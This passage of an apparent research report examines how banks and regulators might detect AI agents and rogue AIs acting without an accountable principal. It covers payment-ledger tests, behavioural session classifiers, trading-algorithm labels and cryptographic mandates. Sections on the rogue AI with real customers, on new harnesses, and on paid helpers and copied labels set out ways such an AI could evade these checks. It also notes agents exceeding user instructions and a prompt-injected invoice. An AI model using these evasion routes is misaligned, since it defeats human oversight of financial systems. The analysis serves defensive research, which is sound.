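The closure test leaves 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier. To estimate how many of them behave like manufactured ones, Ling and colleagues had seven people label a sample of 500 payers as organic, non-organic or ambiguous. A majority agreed on a clear label for 438 payers, 280 of them non-organic. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier to predict these labels from nine features, including the number of payments, the average amount and the number of days active. By majority vote, the classifiers flagged 87.82% of the unattributed payers as non-organic.

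This figure deserves little weight, and the study excludes it from its main results. The labellers saw summaries of the same behaviour that the classifiers used. If the labellers thought frequent tiny payments looked fake, the classifiers learned to flag them, even when a legitimate agent makes them as part of its normal work. Agreement among the three classifiers doesn't make the figure more reliable, since all of them learned from the same labels.

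The figure is also suspiciously high. In tests on the labelled sample, the classifiers recognised only 84% to 85% of the non-organic payers. At that rate, they should flag about 85% of the unattributed payers even if all of them were non-organic, but they flagged nearly 88%. The unattributed payers must therefore differ from the sample, and the error rates measured on the sample don't apply to them. The reported margin of error, about a tenth of a percentage point either way, doesn't account for any of these problems.

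### AI agents, scripts and people

Nobody has labels showing which x402 payments reflect genuine demand, and other attempts to measure it give very different answers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, written with the data firm Artemis, counts 109.6 million transactions worth $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing fake trading and tests. Ling and colleagues' unattributed tier has 20.5 million settlements worth $12.8 million. The two cover different periods, and Visa includes other blockchains, but a filter that leaves internal settlements in would also produce a much larger count. Outsiders can't check whether Visa's filter does this because, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*, Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that projects can't evade them.

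Even if the demand is genuine, the payer may not be an AI. It could be a fifty-line script that buys a weather forecast every hour, or a person who clicks to unlock an article. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to isolate payments by AI agents. Starting from $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

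Hodge then applied two tests for AI. The looser one accepts any payer whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter one also requires activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, AI agents account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

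Both tests assume that an AI agent explores while a script repeats itself. Hodge concedes that an agent that always buys from one service at one price would be classified as a script. It is just as easy to mistake a script for an agent, since a script that buys different amounts of computing time pays varying prices.

Bitquery describes a wallet that paid one recipient about three times a second for 52 days from the middle of July 2026, making 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices. A machine obviously controls the wallet, and the varied prices fit Hodge's idea of an agent. But Hodge's screen for bulk flows would probably remove the wallet before the test for AI, and Bitquery says that the ledger does not record whether an AI is behind a wallet.

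The closure test can't classify this wallet on payments alone either. The recipient had sent only six transactions, so it still held nearly all the money. The payments are real sales if the recipient is an independent seller, but the first half of a loop if the payer's controller owns it.

### A rogue AI with real customers

Suppose a rogue AI sells translations for one cent each. Setting up the business would be easy, as Base's *Accepting payments* explains how to have an agent open a paid service with a single prompt. In a month, outside customers make 300,000 requests and pay $3,000. The AI spends $2,000 on servers and moves $1,000 to its savings wallets.

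All the customers' payments come from outside the AI's cluster, and the AI pays an outside company for servers. The closure test would put both kinds of payment in the unattributed tier, along with those of every honest seller. The $1,000 in savings looks like any business's retained profit. An AI that earns and spends in the real economy passes the test because it doesn't need to fake any transactions.

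Closure is more useful against an AI that invents a past for itself. An AI could pay itself $3,000 a month through a pretend employer, return the money each time, and show $36,000 of annual income with only $3,000 of capital. This makes a convincing payday less expensive to fake than it looked earlier, when somebody had to keep supplying the wages. An analyst who can see both transfers would find the loop. Ling and colleagues could follow money across the whole of Base, but a bank often can't see both transfers because the pretend employer may have its account elsewhere.

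Large shares of x402 settlements are fictitious or internal, but that doesn't suggest rogue AIs would often use loops. Operators on x402 could gain from looking busy, whereas an AI that wants to avoid attention has no such reason to make millions of unnecessary payments.

Public ledgers may also become less informative. Circle offers a service that collects signed x402 payments and settles only the net amounts on the blockchain, in batches, to save on gas. If wallet A pays wallet B $5 and B pays A $5 before the next batch, the two payments cancel and the ledger might not show either. A fast loop like lnpay's could largely disappear from the ledger, and so could the time of each purchase. Circle would still have the signed authorisations, but an investigator would have to ask for them.

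## Adding evidence from the login session

An account that pays an electricity bill at 3:00 and moves spare cash into savings a minute later could belong to a night worker, someone with two standing orders, or someone with an AI agent. Months of further transactions may not show which, but the session log might. If there was no session at 3:00, the transactions came from the bank's scheduler or through a programming interface. Otherwise, the log contains the typing, scrolling and clicks that led to them.

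Session data also accumulates much faster than payment data. A typical household takes months to make 100 payments, while an agent can produce 100 recorded clicks, scrolls and keystrokes in one visit to a website.

*An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a system that checks transactions for card fraud and money laundering, and sessions for signs of account takeover. Walusimbi and Ssentongo tested it only on synthetic data. According to *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), session checks that continue after login can detect a takeover that happens once the real customer has logged in. A customer who logs in and then lets an AI agent control the browser produces a similar change partway through the session.

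Most controlled experiments on today's AI agents use session data because researchers can produce it themselves. They build or monitor a website, send agents to it, and know who made every click. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 1,050 browsing tasks to each of 14 AI models. Collecting the data took about three days, and paid model services cost $2,890. A similar experiment on ledgers would need thousands of funded accounts and months of payments.

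### How agents type, scroll and click

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each. The researchers also recorded 546 sessions by 56 undergraduates.

The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, and their gaps varied a lot. The gaps were between 0.6 and 9.5 milliseconds for agents that typed. Three agents pasted their text instead, and Claude usually changed the contents of a field without typing. The students moved the mouse continuously, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next thing they clicked. Agents also scrolled in jumps, and most scrolled less than the students, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further on average.

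The researchers trained a classifier on 50 such behavioural features, using 80% of the sessions and keeping the rest for testing. They report its accuracy as F1, the F measure from the tests of FRAUDAR. F1 combines precision, the share of sessions attributed to an agent that really are that agent's, with recall, the share of the agent's sessions that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

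Suppose a classifier attributes 100 sessions to Comet, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 Comet sessions. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 (90/120), and its F1 is 0.82. When there are several classes, researchers usually average their F1 scores.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a classifier using only behaviour had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9994 each, or about one error in 1,500 test sessions. A classifier using only browser details, such as fonts and screen size, scored 0.82, mainly because three of the agents had identical details when they ran on the same computer. A classifier that used both made no errors.

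That perfect score is weaker evidence of a low false positive rate, because only about 109 of the test sessions were human. With no false positives in 109 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or 27,000 false positives in a million human sessions. The uncertainty is larger because the sessions came from at most 56 people and so were not all independent.

The researchers also turned on the free AI-bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because the agent identified itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on the same seven agents on the same website, and it doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

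*Whose Agent Are You?*, the June 2026 attribution study, used a smaller sample but added ordinary web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. Six agents and three crawlers made 30 runs each, and 30 people took part. The site had seven pages, some designed to reveal how an agent reads a page. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only two of the agents clicked it. Behavioural features identified the agents and the people with 100% accuracy. That test excluded the crawlers because they produced no clicks or typing.

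Some of this accuracy may come from unfinished tasks. The features included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, whereas the people had instructions to complete all seven pages. A bank could not rely on that difference, because an agent that pays a bill has to reach the last page of the payment form. Agents' habits also vary between products and versions. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text in the FP-Agent experiment, but the ChatGPT agent in the attribution study typed it character by character.

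### How few features are enough

Many bot detectors sort visitors into only two groups, humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three misclassified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth misclassified none. The researchers also trained three kinds of model with agents as a third group, and none of these missed an agent in any of its ten runs.

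They then tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five out of 17 behavioural features, and separately removed features one at a time. Two features, how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied, were enough to catch every agent without wrongly flagging any humans or bots. With those two, the average F1 for humans, bots and agents was 0.904, because the classifier still confused some humans with bots. The best set of five features raised it to 0.991.

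A classifier using only the straightness of the pointer's path also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every session as an agent. The three groups were the same size, so two thirds of its alarms were false. A claim that a detector catches all agents therefore means little without its false positive rate.

The two useful features, few mouse movements and clicks of nearly constant length, come from the automation interface, the software that passes an agent's commands to the browser. The classifier did not need the features designed to capture pauses while a language model computes its next action. Imitating human mouse movements through the same interface did not help the agents avoid detection, though the study did not test agents that control a computer in other ways.

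The detector may therefore be recognising automation rather than AI. A company's script that fills in bank forms through the same interface might look just like Claude. The study can't rule this out because its bots were synthetic, with features drawn from distributions the researchers chose.

The human data also has a weakness. It came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and included no typing or scrolling. When Choudhary and colleagues removed the typing and scrolling features, the classifiers still caught every agent. But they kept the frequency of mouse movements as a feature, and people probably move the mouse much more while solving a visual puzzle than while reading a bank statement, so the gap between people and agents could be smaller on a bank's website.

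### New harnesses, tasks and models

The detectors do much worse on sessions that differ in some way from their training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues first ran all 14 models in the same harness, the software that lets a model operate a browser. It gives the model a screenshot or the page's code, then turns the model's answer into clicks and keystrokes. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, and the researchers trained classifiers on these sessions to tell the models apart.

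The study's headline F1 of 96% comes from one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% for guessing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with six models and two harnesses.

| Training data | Test data | F1 for six models |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80 to 0.83 |
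| One harness | The other harness | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74 to 0.81 |

Random guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained on only one harness was nearly useless on the other. It had learned how each model behaves in that harness rather than patterns that hold across harnesses. No existing training data would match an AI that used its own harness.

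Timing was the most informative kind of feature, and adding random pauses between actions made a classifier trained on normal sessions much less accurate. Retraining it on sessions with pauses restored most of the accuracy, partly because the new classifier relied more on where agents clicked and which keys they pressed. A bank could retrain its classifier when a popular shopping agent changes its timing, because it can run that agent itself and record its sessions, but it has no such sessions from a rogue AI to train on.

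When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 for behaviour alone dropped from 0.9994 to between 0.63 and 0.80. The F1 also falls when the classifier confuses one agent with another, so it doesn't show how often agents were mistaken for students. Adding browser details raised the F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but each agent had run on the same few systems in every task. An agent that works inside a customer's own browser may have the same browser details as the customer.

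Classifiers transferred even less well to another website. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, those trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, had an F1 of only 26% to 30%. A bank would therefore need to record agents on its own site.

The same study tested whether a classifier could detect models it had not been trained on. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, but when it was left out of training, the AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four task sets. On those sets, the classifier tended to rate Seed-2.0-Lite as more familiar than the models it had trained on. A rogue AI built on an unfamiliar model could likewise pass for a popular shopping agent.

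### From test websites to bank accounts

An agent that connects through a bank's programming interface produces no typing or clicks to analyse, but the bank can still time its requests. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, request timing alone identified the visitor 85.7% of the time, but it was worst at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.54. The requests were also much more frequent than payments usually are, since a visitor might request dozens of pages and files before making one payment.

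Session length matters too. FP-Agent needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best accuracy, or one minute when it also used browser details. A customer who pays a saved payee may log out sooner than that.

Student volunteers are also a poor substitute for a bank's customers, who include people with tremors, people who use screen readers instead of a mouse, and people who bank only on their phones and have no mouse pointer. The most important feature in FP-Agent's combined classifier was whether a visitor pasted text, but customers also paste text, such as account numbers from invoices. A bank would have to measure such a detector's false positives separately for these groups before using it.

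Comparing customers with their own earlier sessions would avoid some of these errors. However, *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* warns that injuries, stress and new habits can change how someone uses a device. The method also requires the bank to record customers' behaviour throughout every session, which raises privacy concerns. Like the test of a customer's usual payment hours, it doesn't help if an AI has used the account from the start.

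Recognising an agent also becomes less informative as more customers use one. If one customer in ten uses an agent, legitimate automation will cause nearly all the alarms from even a perfect session detector.

A session log can't show who authorised the agent either. If a customer and a thief both use Comet, the typing and scrolling may look the same. Some of the agents Mills reported on appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, and an agent would probably click the same way before and after it did so. Even if the agent identified itself with a cryptographic signature, the bank would need a record of what the customer had asked for.

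## Using labels for declared automation: the example of trading rules

A bank may be able to tell from session logs that software is operating an account, but it could also ask customers to declare it. Programs have done much of the trading on stock and futures exchanges for years, and regulators or exchanges in several countries already require traders to label automated orders. They still check the orders themselves for manipulation, but they can compare what they find with what the trader declared.

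### What the labels record

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on 15 May 2013. According to Deutsche Börse's *High-frequency trading*, firms that trade directly on the Frankfurt Stock Exchange have had to flag their algorithms since 1 April 2014. *Algo flagging*, a presentation by the German derivatives exchange Eurex, says flags are needed because one trader is no longer directly responsible for each action, and when machines trade, it is hard to prove that anybody intended to break the rules. According to Parsons, in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany*, the flag had to cover the whole decision process behind an order, including any other algorithm involved.

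MiFID II, the EU's rulebook for financial markets, has applied since 2018 and uses simpler labels. A firm gives each of its algorithms a code, and an order can carry one code for the algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one that executed it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) describes investment decision algorithms as those that decide what to buy or sell. Execution algorithms handle things like timing and the choice of exchange.

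Under CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), traders on the group's US futures exchanges must mark manual orders Y and automated orders N. Order messages have had to include the tag since June 2011, and it became part of the exchange's rules on 2 January 2020. An order counts as automated if a person types it in but an execution algorithm feeds it into the market, so an N doesn't show that a program decided to trade. The EU, by contrast, has separate codes for the decision and the execution.

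India has extended labels to small investors' automated orders. According to *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*, a guide by the broker Angel One, every algorithmic order must carry an ID assigned by the exchange, whether the order comes from a broker, a software provider or a registered retail trader. Customers who connect their own programs to a broker also need a static IP address, meaning one that doesn't change, according to the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE, 2025).

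China requires traders to report on their programs before they begin trading. Foreign investors who trade mainland shares through Hong Kong must describe their account, capital, leverage, strategy, software and technical system, according to Simmons & Simmons' *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*. They must report any material change within five trading days. The futures rules follow the same principle, which Chambers' *CSRC Released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading* summarises as "report first, trade later".

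| Market | What the trader declares | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The algorithms behind each order | In force since 2014, now alongside the EU rules |
| EU | Codes for the deciding and executing algorithms | In force, with a wider reform under discussion |
| US futures (CME Group) | Whether each order is manual or automated | In force |
| India | An exchange-assigned ID on each algorithmic order | Fully in force since April 2026 |
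| China | The trader's account, strategy and software | Futures rules in force since October 2025 |

Most of these rules are settled, though some details are still changing. CME Group's *Rulebook Harmonization*, a list of its current notices, still included the indicator in 2026. India's markets regulator, SEBI, set 1 April 2026 as the date for its full framework and barred brokers who missed earlier milestones from signing up new customers for automated trading. On 22 November, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that NSE was tightening its static IP rules for retail traders. China's futures rules took effect on 9 October 2025 and gave existing users of trading programs six months to report, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*.

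The EU's future rules are less certain. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, considered amending the technical standards in 2025 but proposed no changes, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends a single system in which firms report each transaction once, but leaves the choice of data fields for later. CMS's *ESMA* (2026) notes that the next steps depend on laws still under negotiation in July.

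### Following one order through the EU fields

Suppose a pension fund lets an investment firm trade on its behalf. One of the firm's algorithms decides to buy 5,000 shares in a carmaker, and another splits the purchase into smaller orders and sends them to an exchange. A regulator looks into one of the trades because the share price jumped just afterwards.

The trade has an identification code that links it to an order in the exchange's records. A standard known as RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), sets out what those records contain. With invented algorithm codes, the fields that identify the parties would look like this:

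| Field | What it records | Entry for this order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange member that submitted the order | The investment firm's 20-character company code |
| 2 | Whether a client sent it through the member's direct access | False |
| 3 | Client | The pension fund's company code |
| 4 | Person or algorithm behind the investment decision | VALUE07 |
| 5 | Person or algorithm behind the execution | SPLIT02 |

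The exchange must keep order records for five years and provide them when a regulator asks. The firm must also report the completed trade by the end of the next working day. Both duties appear in the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 24.6.2016* (2016), the adopted text of RTS 24. The trade report also contains the algorithm codes, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), or RTS 22.

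RTS 22 requires a firm to give each set of program code or trading strategy its own identifier, use that identifier consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm. The regulator can therefore collect all of VALUE07's orders from the past year and check whether prices often jumped after them. But VALUE07 is only a name the firm chose, so the regulator has to ask the firm what the algorithm does and who is responsible for it.

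If a fund manager had picked the shares, field 4 would identify the manager by national identification number. When several people share a decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. It does the same when a person and an algorithm both take part in the execution. The record therefore reflects the firm's own view of who or what was responsible, which an investigator may want to check.

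The EU fields have no place to record a retail customer's AI agent. Suppose the agent picks a share and places the order through a broker that is a member of the exchange. Field 3 contains the customer's national number. Field 4 stays blank because nobody inside the broker made the investment decision, and field 5 may identify the broker's own routing algorithm. The order looks the same as if the customer had chosen the share. The separate trade report has fields for a person who decides on a client's behalf, such as a relative with power of attorney, but not for a program that does so.

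### Why Regulation AT failed

The US came close to adopting a much more demanding system. In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required certain automated trading firms to register with the agency even if they held no customer money, hand over their source code on request without a subpoena, and apply specified risk controls to their orders.

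CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) reports that the agency received 54 comment letters on its original proposal and another 19 after a public meeting. All 19 of the later letters expressed concern. In November 2016 the agency issued a revised version, which reduced the levels of risk controls from three to two, and received 27 more letters. Critics objected to registration and to the access to source code, and said the detailed controls would overlap and cost more than they were worth.

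In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional". The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal would have locked in a 2015 list of controls while technology kept changing. The agency instead proposed three broad principles under which exchanges would prevent and report disruptions from electronic trading of any kind.

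Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, pointing to accidents that automated trading had already caused. A coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In autumn 2019, message traffic in one interest-rate futures market rose tenfold, and the exchange responded by raising penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam argued that pre-trade controls on messages could have prevented the surge.

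Few of the objections apply to CME Group's one-letter tag, which became an exchange rule six months before the vote. A firm can mark an order N without registering or disclosing its strategy. But the tag only shows that a program was involved, while source code could show an investigator what the program was built to do. Banks that wanted customers to declare their agents would probably face a similar trade-off between how much a label reveals and how many people are willing to supply it.

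### Comparing labels with behaviour

Once honest traders label their programs, automation alone is no longer suspicious. The regulator can look instead for activity that seems mechanical but has no label, and for labels that don't fit the behaviour.

Shanghai Futures Exchange (2025) has a rule that helps detect unlabelled automation. Traders must file a report if, at least ten times in a day, they place and cancel ten or more orders within one second. No person could do this by hand, so a trader who reaches the threshold without filing is either hiding a program or unaware of the rule. Accounts under common control count as one, so a trader can't stay below the threshold by spreading orders among them.

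The exchange also requires a report when a program sets the contract, direction, size, price and timing of an order. This rule covers a program that buys one contract a day, but the exchange could hardly recognise such a slow program from its orders, so it has to rely on honest reporting.

CME Group can find some contradictory labels with a simple search, without any model of how people trade. It gives each operator an ID, and a team that runs an automated system can share one. The team may send only automated orders under its shared ID, so a team order marked Y (manual) must be wrong.

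A code like VALUE07 allows a closer comparison, because the regulator can learn how that algorithm usually behaves. Suppose the algorithm has cancelled about 2% of its orders for a year and then cancels 60% of them in one afternoon. The firm may have changed the algorithm without giving it a new code, another program may be using the code, or the market may have been unusually volatile. The regulator can ask the firm what happened, and the firm should have records to support its answer.

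The earlier example of a bank with a million accounts shows how much labels could help. Of those accounts, 100,000 are legitimately automated and 100 are AIs with no accountable principal. Suppose the bank keeps the same detector, which flags 90% of automated accounts and 1% of people, but ignores every labelled account, and none of the 100 AIs has a label.

| Share of legitimate automation with a label | Accounts flagged | Real alarms |
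|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99,089 | 1 in 1,101 |
| 20% | 81,089 | 1 in 901 |
| 95% | 13,589 | 1 in 151 |
| 100% | 9,089 | 1 in 101 |

Labels help a lot if nearly all automated accounts have them, but very little if only one in five does. Even with complete labelling, 8,999 of the 9,089 flagged accounts belong to people who pay by hand, so wrongly flagging people is then the detector's most important error.

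Copied labels cause more harm. If half of the AIs use a copied label, the bank finds only 45 of the 100 instead of 90, and at 95% labelling only one alarm in 301 is real. A bank that adopted labels would therefore have to keep checking labelled accounts, as a regulator can with VALUE07.

### How well the labels have worked

Germany's first weeks with the flags went badly. Karsten Hiestermann, of the exchange supervisor in the state of Hesse, told a 2014 conference that officials had underestimated the difficulties and that the quality of surveillance had suffered, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*. The supervisor bought new technology to analyse the data but still needed staff to interpret it. Hiestermann thought it was too early to quantify any findings, though the data helped the surveillance team ask questions.

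Firms had flagged between 90% and 95% of orders. The unflagged share isn't an error rate, because some of those orders must have come from people. With so many orders flagged, an investigator learns little from a flag alone. If an exchange received ten million orders a day, at least 500,000 would be unflagged, too many to check by hand for missing labels.

Much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to label. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging* describes the problems of deciding what counts as a distinct algorithm and how to flag different decision-making processes. A client may ask a broker to run an algorithm, so a single order can involve more than one program. Some algorithms also used data from after-hours futures markets that the German law didn't cover.

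Technical limits also made labeling harder. In July 2013 Deutsche Börse told members that two of its trading interfaces would display the new "Regulatory ID" field but could not flag algorithmic orders, so members could not use those interfaces to meet their obligation. A bank that wanted to label payments would need a suitable field in every system that a payment passes through, including those of other banks.

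Evidence on how regulators use the labels is mostly indirect. Authorities told ESMA that they use transaction data extensively to detect market abuse, but they were referring to the reports as a whole, not the algorithm codes specifically. ESMA also lists data quality among firms' complaints and wants to reassess fields of limited value. The CFTC's economists found that over 96% of futures trading on exchanges was on electronic platforms, but that figure includes trades people entered by hand. Researchers can use the Y and N tags to separate those trades from automated ones if traders fill in the tags correctly.

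CME Group makes clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, partly responsible for the tag being correct. They must check with customers that it is, and must act if they know, or should know, that a customer without exchange membership is getting it wrong. A clearing firm has its own standing with the exchange to protect, so it has a reason to check even if the customer doesn't care.

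### Why payments are harder to label

Bank customers have no equivalent of a clearing firm, need no licence, and far outnumber exchange members. India is the closest test of whether labels can work with the general public, but brokers there have to implement the system, and they can see which customers connect through a programming interface. It is harder for a bank to spot an agent that logs in with its user's password.

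An agent of that kind could get the wrong label without anybody lying. CME Group defines a manual order as one that an individual enters directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touchscreen. If an agent fills in a broker's order form, no individual has entered the order, so it should be marked N. But the broker's software may mark every order from that form Y. NSE defines automated trading as software that generates orders when "certain specified parameters" hold. This definition fits a program that buys when a price falls below 100 rupees better than it fits an agent whose owner told it to invest sensibly.

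Keeping the labels accurate would also be difficult. A model update can change what an agent buys, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the label stays the same, many honest accounts could suddenly stop matching it. If every update requires a new label, the bank has to relearn the agent's normal behaviour each time.

Customers also have little reason to declare an agent. If their bank refuses agents, as JPMorgan does, declaring one would lose them a service they could keep by saying nothing. Trading rules usually make the label a condition of access. A bank could do the same by giving agents their own login, with a spending limit, and labelling everything that comes through it. Robinhood's connection for outside agents would allow this, because the broker can identify orders that arrive through it without relying on customers to declare them.

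An AI could still evade labeling by using the ordinary login and claiming to be a person, or by copying the label of a popular shopping agent. Copying can be easy. Under NSE's instructions for retail platforms, part of the tag is twelve fours followed by a 0, 2 or 4, the same for everyone. India's static IP rule adds some protection, since a copied tag would also have to come from the right internet address, but an AI that had taken over the customer's computer would have that address. Cryptographic credentials for payment agents are harder to copy.

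A rogue AI might also label itself truthfully. It could open an account for a small trading company and declare that software makes all the decisions. Its orders would then match their label, and the fields would lead an investigator to a company code, whether or not anyone at the company was in charge of the AI.

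## Establishing whether a responsible person stands behind the account

A label can truthfully declare that software runs an account and still leave open whether anyone is responsible for it. Whether software makes the payments and whether an accountable principal authorised them are separate questions, so there are four kinds of account:

| | An accountable principal authorised the payments | Nobody accountable authorised them |
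|---|---|---|
| A person enters the payments | A tenant pays the rent by hand | A paid helper types in payments that a rogue AI has chosen |
| Software enters the payments | A payroll system pays a company's staff | A rogue AI pays for its own servers |

The paid helper defeats most of the tests described so far. The session log looks human because a person is typing, and the payments stop when that person sleeps. A bank may be able to hold the helper liable for letting someone else use the account. But the helper didn't choose the payments, may not know what they are for, and can't say who benefits. Money mules, who forward payments on a criminal's instructions, are in much the same position, except that the hidden controller is human.

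The bank in the earlier example has 100,000 legitimately automated accounts and 100 run by AIs with no accountable principal. If 30 of those AIs use paid helpers, a perfect detector of automation would miss them. It would flag the other 70 along with all 100,000 legitimate accounts, so only about one flagged account in 1,430 would be a target. A perfect test for an accountable principal would find all 100, along with any money mules. No such test exists, but several kinds of evidence can each help answer part of the question.

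### Identity checks

Banks check a customer's identity when an account opens. Unless the documents are stolen or forged, this proves who holds the account, but not who chooses the payments. For a company, the bank also asks about beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Rules often set the ownership threshold at about 25%, so a company whose five owners hold 20% each may have to name only the person who runs it. That person could be a stand-in paid to sign the forms.

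Identity checks also go out of date. Many of the mules Westmore and Owen studied had older accounts, so they had probably passed their checks long before the fraud. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a more basic objection from two industry leaders, who said banks had not built their identity controls for software acting as the customer.

### Signatures that identify the software

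Web Bot Auth lets bots sign their requests to websites. The bot's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. For each request, the bot signs a short text made from details of that request. The website rebuilds the text and checks the signature with the public key, a procedure that Visa describes for merchants. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details. Nobody can produce a new signature without the private key, whereas India's trading tags are easy to copy.

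Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to the stablecoin company Eco, Visa developed it with Cloudflare on top of Web Bot Auth, and merchants check signatures against a directory that Visa runs. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets an agent before giving it a key. The agent's request indicates whether it is for product details or a purchase, and includes data to help the merchant recognise the customer.

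A valid signature proves that a request came from a particular approved agent. If 50,000 people use that agent, they all have the same proof, and so does a thief who has stolen one customer's login. The customer data narrows down who made the request, but the merchant relies on the agent to have identified the customer correctly. A missing signature proves little, because an agent can leave it out.

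Mastercard's Agent Pay starts from the card instead. According to *SoK*, a survey of agent payments (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), it gives agents tokens that stand in for the card number and limits how they may use them. A valid token shows which card account is paying and that the payment falls within the limits. A bank that knows which tokens belong to agents could also separate their purchases from the customer's own. *SoK* describes the scheme as a poor fit for frequent small payments like those on x402, because each payment needs a separate authorisation.

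### One purchase from mandate to settlement

A mandate is a signed record of what the customer has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has two kinds. According to its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and a linked payment mandate covers the payment. Each starts as an "open" mandate, which sets limits, and becomes a "closed" one for a specific purchase.

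Suppose a customer wants a certain pair of running shoes for at most $120 and asks an agent to buy them if the price drops by Friday. Based on the accounts by Eco and UCP, the documentation of a shopping standard that can carry AP2 mandates, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The customer signs the open mandates on a trusted screen. They contain the limits, an expiry date and the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
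2. On Thursday night the agent finds the shoes for $112, and the shop signs the terms of the sale.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key while the customer is asleep. The checkout mandate includes the shop's signed terms, so neither side can change them later without detection.
4. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together, and the parties responsible for checking them compare the purchase with every limit. A price of $125 would fail.
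5. The shop's payment processor receives the payment credential, and the card payment settles in the usual way. AP2 itself moves no money.

The customer's statement then shows $112 paid to a shoe shop, as it would if the customer had bought the shoes personally. To learn about the instruction, the bank needs the mandate or a record that refers to it. The parties can also use the mandates and their receipts as evidence if the customer disputes the charge.

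Of the schemes described here, AP2 comes closest to proving the customer's instruction. It shows that somebody with the customer's key approved certain limits and that the purchase stayed within them. But if the customer wanted blue shoes and the mandate didn't mention colour, a red pair would pass every check. An AI that controls the customer's phone might also be able to sign the open mandate, much as the OpenAI model in the Sepolia case could pay with someone else's key.

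Wide limits leave room for fraud as well. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova imagines a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The payment would be within the agent's mandate if the business had authorised it to pay any invoice below £1,000, but would fail if the business had listed its suppliers' verified bank details. The narrower mandate is safer, but the owner has to approve every new supplier.

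Researchers have proposed closer links between people, agents and payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Kite, one of the designs that Zhang, Xiang and colleagues survey, ties each payment to a user, one of the user's agents and a single session, so a session can have less authority than the agent. Another design in the survey, by Acharya, stores on a blockchain a proof of what the user approved and checks the payment against it. These designs would prove more about how authority passed from user to agent, but somebody still has to establish that the "user" is a person and not an AI-controlled wallet.

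| Evidence | What it proves | When it would still be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who the account holder is | The holder has sold access to the account |
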